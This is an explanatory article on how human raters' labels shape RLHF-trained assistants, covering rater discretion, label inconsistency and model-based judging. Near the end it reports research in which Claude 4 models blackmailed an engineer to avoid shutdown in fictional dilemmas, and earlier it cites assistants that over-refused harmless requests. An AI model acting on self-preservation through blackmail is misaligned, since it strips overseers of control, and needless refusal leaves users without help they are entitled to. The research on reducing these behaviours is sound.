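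Raters may disagree often, because many written rules require judgment. One of the rules for DeepMind's Sparrow prohibited microaggressions, which it defined as statements that subtly communicate bias against historically marginalized groups. Raters agreed relatively little on when Sparrow had broken this rule. DeepMind's researchers suggested that better instructions or training might help. Raters' backgrounds might also matter, since someone who has often heard such remarks about their own group might notice ones that others miss. Most of Sparrow's raters (81%) were white, and DeepMind did not report whether raters of different ethnicities applied the rule differently.

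Guidelines also have less control over what raters think to ask during red teaming. A group with many parents might test whether the assistant helps them monitor a child, while a group with many people who grew up with controlling parents might ask what to do after finding a monitoring app on their own phone. The two groups could apply the rules identically and still produce very different training data.

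A developer that wants representative raters first has to decide whom they should represent. The census is an obvious standard for an American company, but most of the company's users may live elsewhere. Its assistant's answers may also affect people who don't use it, such as the worried parent's daughter.

Even a representative group of raters can leave minorities with little influence. If 2% of the population belongs to a religious group, its members will supply about 2% of the comparisons, and a single reward model will mostly reflect everyone else's preferences. A developer could give those members' labels more weight or, as InstructGPT's researchers suggested, train models that adapt to different groups. But the researchers pointed out that such models could still affect people outside the group that chose them. For example, a parent who picked an assistant that shared their views on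 privacy would also be choosing for their daughter.

Representative raters also have little say over rules that someone else wrote. A cross-section of the public that faithfully applied Meta's chatbot standards would still have accepted romantic conversations with minors. When guidelines are detailed, varied views are probably more important among the people who write and review them than among the raters. The raters' makeup matters more when they have real discretion, and a developer that reports only their age, ethnicity and education leaves out much of what could affect their choices.

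### Asking raters how their background affects a judgment

Arzberger and colleagues proposed asking raters how their lives had shaped each judgment, as an alternative to demographic tables. They recruited 30 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and adjusted recruitment to include a wider range of people. Seventeen were white and ten were Black. The task took 32 minutes on average, and five participants later gave hour-long interviews.

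Participants first listed their ethnicity, gender and any disability, and described how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for beauty products. The researchers had filled both with details that might seem unfair. Finally, participants highlighted the passages that had influenced them, tagged each one with the relevant parts of their identity and explained why.

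People drew on different parts of their identity for different texts. One Black woman objected to the job advertisement as a woman, but to the beauty advertisement because it implied that non-white skin was inferior. Another Black woman felt good reading the beauty advertisement's promise of "flawless fairness" because she was unhappy with her skin. A white woman thought the line suggested she wasn't pretty enough. A demographic table would group the two Black women together despite their nearly opposite reactions to the beauty advertisement.

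Some participants also changed their minds. One rated the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its requirement for native English speakers could exclude fluent bilingual people. DeepMind had set a similar requirement when it recruited raters for Sparrow.

Some participants found the method painful because it brought back memories of discrimination, and it made a white participant feel guilty about her advantages. Others wrote very little, and one explanation was just the word "Women". The tags could also be misleading. For example, one participant criticized an advertisement for excluding people with low incomes but tagged the passage with her gender.

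The study gives good examples of why demographic categories are a crude guide to moral judgment, but it is weaker evidence about what causes those judgments. All participants answered questions about their identity before rating anything, which may have encouraged them to explain their ratings in terms of identity. Arzberger and colleagues did not train a model on the results, so we don't know whether training on the explanations would make an assistant fairer.

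The researchers suggested reserving the method for high-stakes or morally difficult cases. At 16 minutes per text, collecting enough judgments to match Anthropic's 44,000 red-team comparisons would take nearly 12,000 hours. At the study's rate of £9 an hour, this would cost just over £100,000, which a large developer could easily afford. Privacy may be a harder problem, because a detailed account of someone's life can identify them even without a name.

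## Whether the labels record raters' intuitions or company policy

Raters can give the developer the same label for different reasons, and even a full account of their lives would not show which reason was behind a given label. Suppose three raters mark answer A, about hiding a monitoring app, as more harmful than answer B, about talking to the daughter. One may think that secret monitoring is wrong. Another may see nothing wrong with it but know that the guidelines prohibit it. The third may have no opinion and only a vague memory of the guidelines, and may pick A because it is longer or because there are 40 comparisons left to do.

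Anyone who wants to change the resulting assistant needs to know which case is typical. If labels mostly record raters' intuitions, hiring different raters could matter more than rewriting the guidelines. If they mostly record company policy, critics should argue with the company. If many labels record neither, the reward model is partly trained on accidents of the labeling process.

### Why matching the policy proves little

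A rater's intuition and the company's policy usually lead to the same choice. Almost everyone, including every developer, thinks a refusal is better than instructions for a bomb, so a label on that pair doesn't show whether the rater followed intuition or policy. Only pairs on which intuition and policy lead to different choices can show this.

Take an invented rater who labels 1,000 pairs and never makes a mistake. On 800 pairs, the rater's intuition and the policy agree. On the other 200 they disagree, and the rater follows the policy half the time. The labels then match the policy on 900 pairs, or 90%. A manager who checked them would probably conclude that the rater was applying the policy faithfully, yet the labels match the rater's own intuitions on 900 pairs too. If a is the share of pairs on which the two agree, and f is the share of the rest on which the rater follows the policy:

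match with policy = a + (1 − a) × f

Real raters also make mistakes, which makes a match harder to interpret:

| Invented rater | Match with policy where intuition agrees (800 pairs) | Match where intuition disagrees (200 pairs) | Overall match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows intuition | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Follows policy on half of the conflicts | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| Aims to follow policy, but clicks at random on 20% of pairs | 90% | 90% | 90% |

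The last two raters have the same overall score but need different remedies, because one disagrees with some of the rules and the other is tired or careless. To tell them apart, the developer would have to know which answer each rater personally preferred, but raters aren't asked for this when they compare answers under guidelines.

The informative pairs become even scarcer if a developer screens raters for agreement, as OpenAI did, or discards comparisons in which a rater chose an unsafe answer over a safe one, as Meta did.

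*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT as an "extension" of the designers, meaning that the raters' judgments stood in for the designers' own. It finds the same idea in earlier projects. In 2019, one team explained a task to its raters with written instructions and about 100 comparisons the researchers had made themselves. A year later, another team aimed to produce summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". This is good evidence of what developers wanted the labels to record, but the labels raters gave may not have matched it.

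### Measuring how much raters decide for themselves

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tried to measure rater discretion directly. They borrow the idea from legal theory and define it as the latitude raters have in applying a developer's principles. Judges also apply general rules to cases nobody foresaw, and sometimes have to decide which of two principles matters more. But judges usually explain their decisions, and other courts can review them, whereas a rater records only a choice.

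The method starts with a list of principles. For each principle, a judge decides which of two answers follows it better, or that neither clearly does. Every pair then falls into one of three groups:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favors an answer, and none favors the other.
- **Conflict:** some principles favor one answer and some favor the other.
- **Indifference:** no principle favors either answer.

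Raters need discretion when the principles conflict or favor neither answer, because the principles don't settle those pairs. Buyl and colleagues argue that when there is a consensus among the principles, the rater has nothing left to decide. They use the term "discretion arbitrariness" for the share of consensus pairs on which the rater chose the other answer.

When principles conflict, the researchers calculate how often a rater sides with each principle over each of the others. If avoiding harm and being helpful conflict on 50 pairs, and the rater sides with avoiding harm on 40, avoiding harm has a "supremacy" of 80% over being helpful. The researchers use the Bradley-Terry formula, with principles in place of answers, to turn these percentages into a priority score for each principle. The "discretion discrepancy" measures how differently two raters, or a rater and a model, order the principles.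 It is 0% if the two orders are identical and 100% if one is the reverse of the other.

In one real example, a user wanted to invent work experience to get a job as a lawyer. In one answer, the model offered to help fix the user's résumé. In the other, it asked whether the résumé was bad because the user hadn't done the things it claimed. The principles of being helpful and being non-threatening favored the offer. The principles of avoiding professional advice and serving the common good favored the question. The rater chose the question, in effect settling a conflict between these principles, perhaps without thinking of any of them.

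Buyl and colleagues applied the method to 2,354 harmlessness comparisons from HH-RLHF, the public release of Anthropic's early data, and to 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF. Neither dataset came with a complete list of principles, so the researchers used 21 from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that gathered rules for an assistant from members of the public. They had GPT-4o judge which answer in each pair followed each principle better, showed it the pair in both orders, and excluded the few cases in which the order changed its judgment.

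The table shows how often different judges opposed a consensus:

| Who chose between the answers | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters, harmlessness or safety | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Human raters, helpfulness | – | 20.0% |
| Human raters, overall preference | – | 14.4% |
| Two reward models trained on the raters' choices | 21.8% and 22.9% | 13.6% and 13.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% |
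| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.65% | 0.93% |

Between 15% and 20% of pairs involved a conflict between principles. In HH-RLHF, raters gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, though they did not favor any principle in every conflict. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom, as expected in a task about harm.

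Buyl and colleagues conclude that developers give raters too much discretion, and they compare the process to a kangaroo court in which raters have "unchecked power". The 28.9% figure is weaker support for this than it appears, because a single principle is enough for a consensus if the other 20 are indifferent, and each principle was indifferent on more than half of the pairs. Also, none of the 21 principles mentions privacy, so if GPT-4o judged answer A otherwise harmless, the helpfulness and obedience principles could form a consensus in its favor. A rater's choice of answer B to protect the daughter's privacy would then count as arbitrary.

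Another limitation is that the consensus was made of GPT-4o's own judgments, so GPT-4o almost never opposed it. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that deciding whether an answer "rejects cruelty" takes discretion. Some of the raters' apparent departures from the consensus are probably GPT-4o's mistakes, and others are probably the raters' own. The evidence for the raters' mistakes is that reward models trained on their choices opposed the consensus less often than the raters did, and training averages out some random errors.

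These raters had also never seen the 21 principles. Anthropic had mostly let them interpret harm for themselves, so the study cannot show how often they departed from company policy. The lower figures for PKU-SafeRLHF fit the idea that guidelines limit raters' discretion, because its raters worked with written categories of harm. But the two datasets contain different models' answers, and those in PKU-SafeRLHF may have been easier to tell apart. A developer could get a more direct measure by using the guidelines its raters had, with the people who wrote those guidelines as judges.

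The study also raises doubts about how much of the raters' discretion reaches an assistant. The two reward models ordered the principles fairly similarly to the HH-RLHF raters, with discrepancies of 14% and 21%. The researchers then used these reward models to train two small language models. The language models' discrepancies were 71% and 44%, slightly higher than before training. But the researchers measured a language model's priorities by asking it which answer was better, whereas RLHF trains a model to write answers. A model might learn to write what raters like without getting better at judging other models' answers.

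### What a dataset's topics can show

Another way to look for raters' values is to read the data. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) sorted 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF into seven categories of human values drawn from philosophy and related fields. Five researchers did the sorting, after checking on 200 texts that they understood the categories the same way.

| Category | Share of texts |
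|---|---|
| Information seeking | 36.96% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.75% |
| Duty and accountability | 9.52% |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.61% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.09% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.94% |
| Justice, human rights and animal rights | 3.12% |

Obi and colleagues worry that a model trained on such data will learn a lot about supplying information and little about justice. That may be a fair criticism of what the conversations covered. Most of the dataset came from Anthropic's helpfulness task, so the emphasis on information is unsurprising.

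The percentages don't show what raters preferred, however. The researchers gave each text one category and included both chosen and rejected answers. A fair answer and a bigoted one might both fall under justice, whichever one the rater chose. Raters could also favor a value in every comparison where it matters, even if it appears in just 3% of texts. To measure preferences, the researchers would have to compare the two answers within each pair, as Buyl and colleagues did.

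### Strong guidance that still needs interpretation

Developers' own documents suggest that the labels record both raters' intuitions and company policy. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) used ten questions to review the published documentation of six model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen). The questions included who set the goals, how developers trained raters, and what raters should do when goals conflicted. He concluded that raters had "a substantial level of discretion", but that guidelines and onboarding heavily "groomed" their behavior.

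These two findings are compatible. Onboarding can teach a rater what the company counts as hateful and still leave them to decide whether a refusal is better than a slightly risky answer. Chalkidis found little guidance on such conflicts beyond broad instructions to put one goal first. He also noticed that companies sometimes present raters' choices as the source of an assistant's values, which shifts some responsibility away from whoever wrote the instructions.

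The survey is better evidence about instructions than about labels, because a company can describe a demanding onboarding process without showing that raters later followed their training. Most of the useful detail is also from 2022 and 2023. Chalkidis considered the early documentation good for only three of the six families, and later reports contain little or nothing about raters.

Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that raters would need to use judgment even if they wanted only to follow the rules. His argument comes from hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation. A principle can be clear and still leave open which facts of a case matter, how broadly to read its terms, and how much weight it has against other principles. Raters have to settle whichever of these points the guidelines don't before they can use the principle to choose between two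 answers.

Suppose the rule is "do not help users secretly monitor other people", and a worried parent who wants help monitoring their daughter's phone mentions telling her two years ago that they might check it. One rater could think that the monitoring is no longer secret, and another that the warning doesn't count because she has probably forgotten it. Both are trying to apply the company's rule using their own sense of what parents owe their children. Their labels can't be cleanly classified as policy or intuition, because the raters needed intuition to work out what the policy required.

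For *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), researchers trained a small model on each rater's safety labels to infer the rules the rater seemed to follow, then compared these with rules inferred from the project's official labels. One rater marked answers unsafe if they merely deflected a harmful request. The official labels called deflection safe, but the researchers thought the rater's view was reasonable because the written policy didn't specify whether deflecting was enough. Labels also differed on answers that responded to a harmful request with a follow-up question, which the policy didn't clearly cover either. A simple check against the official labels would have counted both cases as rater mistakes.

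Razeghi's argument shows that interpretation is unavoidable, but not that there is always much of it. A rater who checks whether a false story carries a disclaimer has very little to interpret. Razeghi's evidence that principles often fail to settle a comparison comes from Buyl and colleagues, and some of the pairs they count as indifferent may just be two similar answers with nothing moral at stake. He suggests that developers should record why one principle outweighed another, much as a court publishes its reasons, so that other people can review the decision. That suggestion doesn't depend on how large the problem is.

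### Labels that may record neither

A rater can also produce a label without having a view on the question. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers have spent years improving how they use raters' answers but have hardly asked whether those answers are preferences.

Older research on surveys and decisions helps explain what raters' labels record. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave nearly unrelated answers. They apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, and researchers now call such answers "non-attitudes". People also form preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so they choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10% mortality rate". Others hold firm views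 but understand the question differently. For example, one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of this in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets in which people scored answers or prompts on scales up to 100. In PRISM, one person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a friendly greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, one person rated the harm of a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100, but rated a reworded version at 0.

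Across PRISM, people's scores for near-identical items differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of cases. The researchers looked more closely at 44 of these in which the prompt and answer were exactly the same:

| Researchers' classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | Scores of 10, 50 and 100 for a greeting |
| Preference formed on the spot | 14 | Scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model |
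| Failure of the task | 4 | Scores of 47 and 1 for an answer that only repeated the prompt |
| Genuine but unsettled view | 1 | Scores of 63 and 85 for an answer agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person |

The 57% share of non-attitudes does not mean that most labels reflect no real opinion, because the researchers chose cases where the scores differed and classified them themselves. Many of the non-attitudes were also about greetings and other generic text, where it matters little if a rater has no moral views. For PluriHarms, the best evidence comes from three pairs of prompts with the same meaning. The same person's ratings of the two versions were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. Most judgments of harm were therefore fairly consistent, but a sizable minority depended on the wording.

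The inconsistency also appeared to bias the results toward lower harm ratings. The less consistent half of PluriHarms raters gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. This would be a serious problem for a developer who assumed that raters' errors were random and would cancel out.

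Part of the pattern could come from the scale. A rater who thinks almost everything is very harmful will give scores between 90 and 100, which leaves little room for inconsistency. Removing inconsistent raters would then remove lenient ones, whether or not they had real opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that nobody has yet shown that such filtering improves a reward model. They also acknowledge that a choice between two concrete answers may be easier than the judgments in the survey research, and scores from 0 to 100 probably vary more than comparisons do.

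Other studies found labels that departed from both intuition and policy because raters judged the wrong thing. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* describes a rater who judged the whole exchange instead of only the model's reply, so a good refusal could be labeled unsafe because the user's request was unsafe. *PAM* (2025) reports a similar problem from a pilot in which experienced raters scored how well answers complied with a written policy. They tended to confuse compliance with general quality, and they marked answers down for faults in the prompt. Labels made this way reflect how well someone wrote the answer or the question.

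*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested whether raters recognize their own choices. The researchers swapped raters' recorded preferences, and the raters did not notice, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. The raters may have had no real preference, or they may have forgotten a choice they made for good reasons. The more worrying result for developers is that reward models learned from the unreliable labels while the usual measures of their quality looked normal.

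### Giving raters more to think about

Raters may answer carelessly because developers put too little care into how they ask. *Aligning to Illusions* recommends asking raters to state their criteria before they choose, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating some items to find out which judgments are stable.

For *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) recruited five computer science graduate students, each of whom chose a request that people disagree about, such as whether homosexuality is a sin or how to cheat on an exam. The students spent about ten minutes ranking four answers, and also wrote down the ideal answer and what an assistant should consider.

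The students then spent about 35 minutes exploring a decision tree that a language model had generated for the request. The tree might start with what the user is trying to do, then move to what could go wrong if the assistant helped, and then to whether to refuse, redirect or comply. Each path ended in a different answer, which the student could mark as ideal, acceptable or unacceptable.

Two of the five changed their ideal answer. One had wanted the assistant to begin an answer about skin-whitening products with the harm they do, but later preferred that it explain the history and the market and let the user decide what to ask next. The other three kept their answers but added reasons, considerations or an offer of help. One of them had wanted the assistant to refuse to polish an essay calling European colonization a blessing. The student considered allowing it as a class exercise, but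 returned to the refusal after deciding that people would use this as a loophole.

A developer would learn much more from these explanations than from a ranking. The student's final answer about the essay did not change, but the student had now considered an exception and could explain why it failed. Another student's comments support the suspicion that quick rankings record personal taste. Ye and colleagues had asked participants to think about an assistant for many kinds of people, but this student recalled that ranking was more about "what would I prefer?"

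But the study can't show that the later answers were more genuine. Everyone did the ranking first and spent far longer on the second task, and there was no comparison group that thought for another 35 minutes without the model. The language model also chose which considerations to show, so it may have shaped the students' views while drawing them out. Three students became more confident in their answers and two became less confident, one of them because they had gained more clarity. If people form preferences while answering, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue, a longer procedure may produce a better-informed preference without revealing one that already existed. That could still be useful, since most people would rather a company learn from a considered judgment than a hasty one.

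### What raters can report about their own work

The simplest way to learn whether raters followed their intuitions or company policy seems to be to ask them. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) includes comments from raters who looked back, a month later, on tweets they had labeled for toxicity. One rater was "still confused about many tweets" labeled without written criteria, and another thought the interpretation could depend on context. One rater had few doubts about the toxicity labels made with written criteria, but still found a separate question, about whom the tweet was aimed at, confusing in a couple of cases.

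Such comments are useful because raters can report things that nobody else records, such as how long they had for each comparison, whether the rules changed halfway through a project, and whether anyone answered their questions. Chalkidis points out that journalists have reported since 2023 on rating work that companies outsource, mainly to poorer countries, and that the companies' technical documents do not mention this work. If a rater has two minutes for a comparison and the guidelines run to 200 pages, the rater is unlikely to apply them carefully, even if the company intended that.

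Testimony is less reliable on how often something happens, because people with complaints may be more willing to talk. It is also a poor guide to why a rater made a particular choice, since people who don't notice that someone has swapped their answer may sincerely explain a choice they didn't make. A developer could test the effect of time pressure more directly by giving the same raters some comparisons with a short deadline and others with a long one, and checking whether the short deadline moves their labels away from the guidelines.

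### Same raters, same answers, different rules

A similar experiment could largely settle whether the labels record raters' intuitions or company policy. Researchers would write two sets of guidelines that differ on a few points. Rule X might prohibit helping anyone secretly monitor another person, while rule Y allows it for parents of children under 18. Each rater would judge some randomly assigned pairs of responses under X and the rest under Y, and would see a few pairs twice under the same rule. The question put to raters would have to be worded the same way throughout, because Balagopalan and colleagues found that wording alone can change people's judgments.

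Suppose that on pairs like answers A and B, raters follow the guidelines 60% of the time, follow their own view 30% of the time, and click at random on the remaining 10%. Suppose also that two thirds of their own views are against monitoring. The share of labels marking answer A as more harmful would be:

under rule X: 60% + 20% + 5% = 85%

under rule Y: 0% + 20% + 5% = 25%

The difference, 60 percentage points, is how often raters follow the guidelines. The repeated pairs would show how often raters click at random. A rater who clicks at random changes their answer half the time, so if 10% of labels were random, 5% of the repeated labels would change. The remaining 30% of labels would come from intuition. Real results would be messier, because raters misread rules and remember pairs they have seen, but even a rough estimate would be more informative than the overall rate at which labels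 match company policy.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, ran an experiment that comes fairly close. They randomly divided 60 raters into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Fleiss's kappa corrects their agreement for chance:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
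|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Raters were assigned to groups at random, so their own views should have been similar on average, and the detailed guidelines very probably caused the higher agreement. Raters who received the short definition agreed with each other no more than those giving their personal opinions, and the two groups tended to disagree about the same posts. This suggests that when raters are told briefly to apply the company's standard, without enough detail to show what it is, they mostly apply their own intuitions. Anthropic's short red-team instructions were of this kind, while Meta's and the Peking team's guidelines were closer to the detailed version.

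The experiment dealt with hate speech, not with choices between an assistant's answers, and each rater saw only one set of instructions. It also does not show how far guidelines can push people against their own views. If every post had divided the raters in the same proportion, agreement of 73.9% would correspond to a split of about 85 to 15, and 93.7% to a split of about 97 to 3. The guidelines could have produced this change just by bringing about one in eight raters over to what most already thought.

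A rule that most raters reject would be a harder test of whether labels follow company policy. Using OpenAI's example of the tobacco company, researchers could tell half of the raters to prefer a business plan without moral objections and the other half to prefer an answer that raises such objections.

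## How much still depends on human raters now that models apply written rules

A developer could also give a model the rule about tobacco business plans and have it choose between the answers. Anthropic tried replacing raters this way in 2022, and other developers followed. In the best-documented assistants of 2022 and 2023, such as Anthropic's early assistant and Llama 2, much of the moral behavior can fairly be attributed to raters' comparisons of which answer was less harmful. Companies still employed many raters in 2025 and 2026, but according to public evidence, fewer of them were deciding what is harmful.

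### A model in the rater's place

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues still used human raters' comparisons to teach helpfulness, but a model supplied all the harm labels for training. The researchers guided the model with a "constitution" of 16 short principles for each of two stages, which they had chosen in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research.

The first stage began with a model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, so it often complied with harmful requests. The researchers gave it 182,831 red-team prompts. People had written 42,496 of these, and a model had written the rest. After each reply, the researchers instructed the model to list what was harmful about it, then to rewrite it. In one example, the model recommended an app for getting into a neighbor's wifi, criticized this as an invasion of privacy, and wrote a new reply advising against it. Answer A, about hiding a monitoring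 app on a daughter's phone, might be criticized and rewritten in the same way. The researchers repeated the critique and rewrite four times per prompt, then trained a fresh model to imitate the rewritten replies.

In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each prompt. The researchers gave both answers to another model, the judge, with one randomly chosen principle, such as choosing the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say", and recorded the probability it assigned to each. If the judge gave answer B a probability of 80%, they trained the reward model to predict 80%, which means scoring B higher than A by ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39.

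The researchers also tried having the judge reason step by step before choosing. This pushed its probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and the assistant learned to give more extreme answers. They fixed this by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, so that no single label implied a gap above 0.41 between the two answers' scores. The strength of each moral preference therefore depended partly on a limit the researchers chose because it worked.

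The final reward model was trained on 182,831 harmlessness comparisons by the judge and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons by human raters. In tests, raters found the resulting assistants less harmful than Anthropic's earlier ones at the same level of helpfulness, and the assistants almost never gave evasive refusals. But with too much training, they became preachy or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

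This is good evidence that a model can do the job, but weaker evidence that it does the job better than people. Anthropic told the raters in these tests to penalize evasiveness, but had not told the raters who trained the older assistants to do so. It was therefore judging the earlier raters' work by a standard it had adopted later.

### Turning rater guidelines into yes-or-no checks

Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI thought principles like these were too vague for a product. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), they objected that such principles leave the model "a large amount of discretion to decide what is harmful". They wanted to specify which requests an assistant should refuse, and in what tone.

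They started from the kind of instructions a developer writes for raters. For a request that the assistant should refuse, a rater might give 7 points to a short apology and refusal, take off a point for each fault, such as judgmental language, and give 1 point to an answer with prohibited content. The researchers split such instructions into short statements, for example that the answer contains an apology or that it criticizes the user's values. A grader model then estimated the probability that each statement was true. Sparrow's developers had also separated their rules, but had relied on raters to judge violations. In simplified form, the reward is:

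reward = helpfulness score + sum of (weight × probability that the statement is true)

Suppose a developer adds a rule against secret monitoring, and the statement "the answer helps with secret monitoring" has a weight of −4. Answer A has a helpfulness score of 2, and the grader gives the statement a probability of 0.95, so its reward is 2 − (4 × 0.95) = −1.8. Answer B has a helpfulness score of 1 and a probability of 0.05, so its reward is 1 − (4 × 0.05) = 0.8. Training therefore favors answer B.

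Raters' comparisons still produced the helpfulness score. For the safety part, the researchers labeled just 518 answers themselves and used them to adjust the grader's prompts. They fitted the weights to model-written examples. The largest grader judged 94% of the statements correctly, but a grader trained with roughly 0.5% as much computing power judged only 75% correctly, so the method depended on a very capable model.

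The researchers compared this with safety training based on labels from raters who knew the company policy and had labeled similar prompts for months. They judged the resulting assistants' answers themselves, without knowing which assistant had written which:

| Safety training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests answered | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only helpfulness | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
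| Raters' labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rules produced the better combined score, but a developer that cares most about preventing unsafe answers might choose the assistant trained on raters' labels. The mistaken refusals also don't show that the raters had poor moral judgment, because their data contained too few examples of bad refusals. The first assistant trained on that data refused every harmless request in the test, and the researchers then repaired the data. Some raters did make substantive mistakes, such as favoring answers about self-harm that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries.

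Two details in the paper suggest that harmlessness comparisons may not be the main source of an assistant's moral behavior. Raters' safety data made up only about 1% of the reward model's data, even for the assistant trained on their labels. Reinforcement learning on helpfulness alone also made the model somewhat safer, although the helpfulness data contained no unsafe requests. Mu and colleagues suspected that this data encouraged politeness, which may go along with safety. If so, raters can influence an assistant's moral behavior even when they judge only helpfulness.

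### Teaching the assistant the rules themselves

With both of these methods, the assistant learns from scores and never has to learn the text of the rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach it the text, which the company used for its o-series models. These models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The training has four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a model to be helpful, without any safety data.
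2. It shows the model a prompt together with the relevant safety policy, and the model reasons about the policy and answers. A reward model that can also read the policy filters the results.
3. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on what remains, so that the model learns to recall the rules and reason about them unprompted.
4. Reinforcement learning improves the reasoning further, with the same reward model scoring the answers.

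The safety training required no answers labeled by people. In OpenAI's example, a user sends an encoded message asking for a payment method that would keep the police from tracing a porn site. The model decodes the message, recalls the rule against helping people break the law, and refuses. OpenAI reported that o1, the first of these models, was better than GPT-4o at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones.

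A model trained this way might recall a privacy rule when the worried parent writes, then consider whether it covers a sixteen-year-old. The assistant interprets the rule anew in every conversation, whereas a rater used to do so once, for one pair of answers, before the assistant's release.

Anthropic's constitution has also grown into a document that a model can study. In January, the company released *Claude's Constitution* (2026) for anyone to reuse. At more than 35,000 tokens, or word fragments, it is far longer than the 2022 principles. Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the constitution puts principles ahead of rigid rules but keeps a few absolute bans, such as one on helping with biological weapons. Anthropic uses it both to generate training data and to rank answers, so it now serves part of the purpose of both raters' demonstrations and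 their comparisons.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) described experiments with this kind of training at Anthropic. They wanted to know why Claude 4 models, released in 2025, sometimes did terrible things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They mainly blamed gaps in the safety training. The vast majority of the data meant to make Claude 4 helpful, honest and harmless was "standard chat-based RLHF data", which included no examples of a model using tools to act on its own.

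This is the best public evidence that the older kind of feedback was still central at a leading company in 2025. But it doesn't show how many of the judgments came from people, or how many concerned harm. Anthropic had already shown in 2022 that a model could supply the harm labels.

The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas:

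| Extra training | Misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of Claude behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with Claude also discussing its values | about 3% |
| Claude advising users on their own dilemmas, without a final rewrite | 19% |
| The same advice, after Claude rewrote it to fit the constitution | about 1% |

A model judge selected the examples in the second row. When the researchers used the reward model from Claude's RLHF training to select them instead, the results were worse. They thought this reward model was poor at judging proper behavior in such situations. Training on years of comparisons between chat answers had apparently done little to prepare it for cases like blackmail.

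In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, all written by models. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have had perfect scores on the original blackmail test. An earlier model had blackmailed up to 96% of the time. But Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas very similar to the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more than later models in unfamiliar situations.

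Raters did not help produce the advice data. Claude wrote the dilemmas, answered them, and revised its answers using the relevant part of the constitution. Most of the experiments used small and medium-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues don't consider these methods a replacement for good reinforcement learning.

### Old labels and old instructions

Even where a model judges harm, developers still rely on human judgments in less visible ways. Bai and colleagues used more than 18,000 comparisons by raters to evaluate their assistants. These raters decided whether the method had worked, though they didn't teach the assistants what was harmful. Mu and colleagues' 518 labels had a similar role for the grader, but they came from OpenAI's own researchers, whose views of harm are presumably closer to company policy than an average rater's.

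Researchers also still use old labels. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested a new training method on small open models, with a larger model as the judge. They had first trained the small models to imitate the preferred answers in Anthropic's 2022 data. For the harmlessness task, many of these were just the less harmful of two bad answers. The experiment shows how a rater's choice from 2022 can still influence a model in 2026, though it doesn't show what large companies do.

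The instructions have also survived, in a slightly expanded form:

| | Anthropic's red-team raters, 2022 | He and colleagues' model judge, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose the more harmful of two answers | Choose the more harmful of two answers |
| What counts as harm | No definition; sample topics for attacks | Offensive or discriminatory content, help with dangerous or illegal acts, careless advice on sensitive matters |
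| Room for judgment | Interpret harm as they see fit | "use your overall judgement" |

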